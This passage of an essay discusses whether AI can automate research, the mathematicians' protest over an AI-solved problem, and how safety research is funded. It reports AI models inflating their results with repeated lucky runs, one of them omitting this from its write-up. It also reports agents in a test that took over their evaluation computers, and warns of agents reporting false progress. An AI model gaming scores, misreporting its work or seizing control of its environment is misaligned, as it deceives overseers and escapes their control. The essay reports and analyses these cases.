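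The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project. It gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new way of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The standard for comparison was a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper on that method.

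GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. If chance gives scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the true average by about 1.5 points. Both models noted in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores, but Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns.

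Newer models that had probably seen the human paper during training did better but still fell short of it. So the models had trouble both finding a good idea and carrying it out. This was a single task, and the models have improved quickly, but the result is a reason not to assume that lags of years will soon shrink to weeks.

### Checkable answers and the choice of questions

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Successful attempts are easy to identify when a computer can check a proof or run a program, but much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

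METR included some tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet on the design task, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models' judgement seems to be improving too, from a lower starting point.

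Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who finds "very little evidence" that AI can ask powerful questions in mathematics. Patel replies that AI has solved famous problems without that ability, and that AI companies need it even less than mathematicians do. Mathematicians want to understand, while companies mostly want a method that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if nobody can explain it. He also reports an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier, because researchers already knew about attention, its central component. A machine that tirelessly tried many combinations of known ideas might have saved those two years.

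This is a good argument about making AI more capable, but it is weaker for AI safety, where researchers often lack a trustworthy score. For example, they can't simply run a program to check whether a model will stay honest when nothing in its input suggests a test. If automation helps most where answers are easy to check, it could speed up work on building powerful models more than work on understanding them.

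Automated research could also make weak proxy tasks more dangerous. A human team might spend months raising a misleading score, as happened with sparse autoencoders, but a thousand AI agents could exploit the same flaw in an afternoon and report the result as a success.

Some good ideas don't look good by any obvious measure at first. Patel notes in his introduction to *Terence Tao*, an interview about Johannes Kepler, that Copernicus's circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. A program that kept only the most accurate theory would have rejected Copernicus's, much as the goal-based search discarded robots that had found the right route through the maze. Kepler later made the Sun-centred theory accurate by replacing the circles with ellipses. The judgement that kept people interested in Copernicus's theory until then is hard to describe,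 let alone reward automatically.

As agents take over more of the work, another good researcher would help most by choosing questions and checking results. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with two spent choosing the question, six running experiments and two checking the results. If agents do the experiments ten times as fast, the experiments take 0.6 weeks and the whole project takes 4.6, which is only a little over twice as fast. Choosing and checking then take 87 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent.

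Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, similarly expects coding agents to make good ideas much more valuable relative to good execution. When experiments take less work, a researcher can also try an odd idea without giving up a month. This favours open-ended work, provided somebody competent checks what the agents report.

### The mathematicians' statement

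Mathematicians have already had to ask what research is for when machines can supply the answers. In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that thousands of agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, accused OpenAI of copying their approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

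Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a protest, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems and could help people understand mathematics. But they think companies harm the subject by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They also worry that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work.

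Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that somebody understood something new, because people could rarely do it without developing new ideas. A company can now get the solution first and leave the understanding for later, or for somebody else. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods* describes OpenAI's paper as 166 pages with little of the usual explanation. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who signed the statement, compares this to airdropping someone on the summit of Everest rather than having them climb it.

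Even a failed attempt can teach a person a good deal. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He didn't prove it, but he discovered a pattern in the powers for himself. The gaps between the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next gaps are all 6. He found that for nth powers, the gaps eventually settle at n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

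The companies also have a reasonable case. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. Some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, run to thousands of pages that no one person can absorb. He thinks a correct machine proof gives mathematicians another tool, and that working out what it means may help people decide what is worth understanding.

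A true result is also useful before anybody understands it, as lemon juice was against scurvy. Somebody who knows a theorem is true can look for a simpler proof without fearing that the search is hopeless.

Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher whose reply appears alongside Nguyen's, agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But he thinks the medallists should have criticised universities too. Universities judge young mathematicians by their lists of papers, so it seems odd to blame machines for becoming very good at producing results. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will remain bad at the other parts of mathematics.

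The medallists are right about the purpose of mathematics, and this shows that solutions need people with the time to study them. It doesn't show that companies should leave famous problems alone, but a company that wants a benchmark score has little reason to pay people to study the solutions. Interpretability differs somewhat from mathematics, because mathematicians can trust a checked proof that they don't understand, while nobody has an equivalent check that a powerful model is safe.

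### Who pays for the work now

Companies control access to the newest models, so they direct much of the research on them. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September 2026, partly because existing staff moved to that work. Growth picked up after an incident in July, when AI agents being tested took over the computers running their evaluation. The 77 per cent figure doesn't show how much time researchers spent on this work in January, or how much of it went to open questions. Time added in response to an emergency will probably go mostly to urgent problems.

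The UK AI Security Institute funds outside researchers through a programme called the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some also get computing credits. The programme has a practical aim, to keep advanced AI under human control, but it invites work in theoretical fields such as computational complexity and game theory.

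Foundations work in a similar way. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Most areas were fairly specific, but they included simplified models for interpretability and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences offered safety grants lasting one to three years. These grants are shorter than an ordinary NIH grant and far shorter than the lags in TRACES, although a researcher may win several in a row.

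In all three programmes, researchers can choose the question and the method as long as the answer might make AI safer. In Stokes's table, the more theoretical projects are use-inspired basic research. Someone who wants to know what belief is, without any safety use in mind, would do better to apply to a general science agency. The US National Science Foundation, for instance, gave $9 million in 2024 to a project led by David Bau that lets academics experiment on the internal workings of large open models. But that money pays for shared equipment, and researchers still have to find their salaries elsewhere.

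### Ways of dividing the effort

**A reserved share.** A funder can set aside part of its budget for open inquiry and protect it from demands for quick results. A simple model gives an idea of how large that part should be. Let s be the share for open work, p the chance that there will be enough time for it to pay off, and k its value compared with the same amount of directed work if there is time. Each extra researcher usually adds less than the last, which square roots can represent. The total value is then

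√(1 − s) + pk√s,

and it is highest when s / (1 − s) = (pk)².

| Chance that there is time | Best share if open work is worth the same (k = 1) | Best share if it is worth twice as much (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 39% | 72% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | Under 1% | 1% |

For a ten-year project, Erdil would choose a row near the top and Kokotajlo one near the bottom, so they would recommend very different budgets. Reserving 20 per cent of researchers for open work reduces directed output by only about 11 per cent, because the researchers who move were adding the least. The exact shares depend on the model's use of square roots, and the best share is never zero because the model assumes that the first few open researchers are extremely productive.

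**Limited exploration.** The two-week explorations that Nanda's team recommends take little time, and coding agents now let a researcher try more in each one. These explorations can still miss good ideas that look bad for years. Agents that inflate their results could also keep a useless project going by showing false progress at the two-week check.

**Companies and universities.** Company teams could concentrate on urgent problems in new models while universities study questions that will outlast them. The difficulty is that the universities would have poorer equipment and less information. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The largest typical Alignment Project grant would cover roughly two people at that rate, with almost nothing left for their salaries. (OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its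 own models, so its real cost is lower.)

Secrecy is harder to fix with money. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's assessment because it could help competitors, which is understandable, but academics can't build on results they never see. A division of labour would work much better if companies gave outside researchers some protected access to new models and unpublished findings.

More funders could support use-inspired basic research through grants like the Alignment Project's theoretical ones. These grants protect fundamental work from the charge that it is a luxury, and give researchers a reason to keep it relevant as models change. But the sponsor still decides which problems count, and such a sponsor would probably have turned down Maxwell. Applicants also learn to describe the work they already wanted to do as safety research, much as biologists learned to mention a disease in their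 grant applications.
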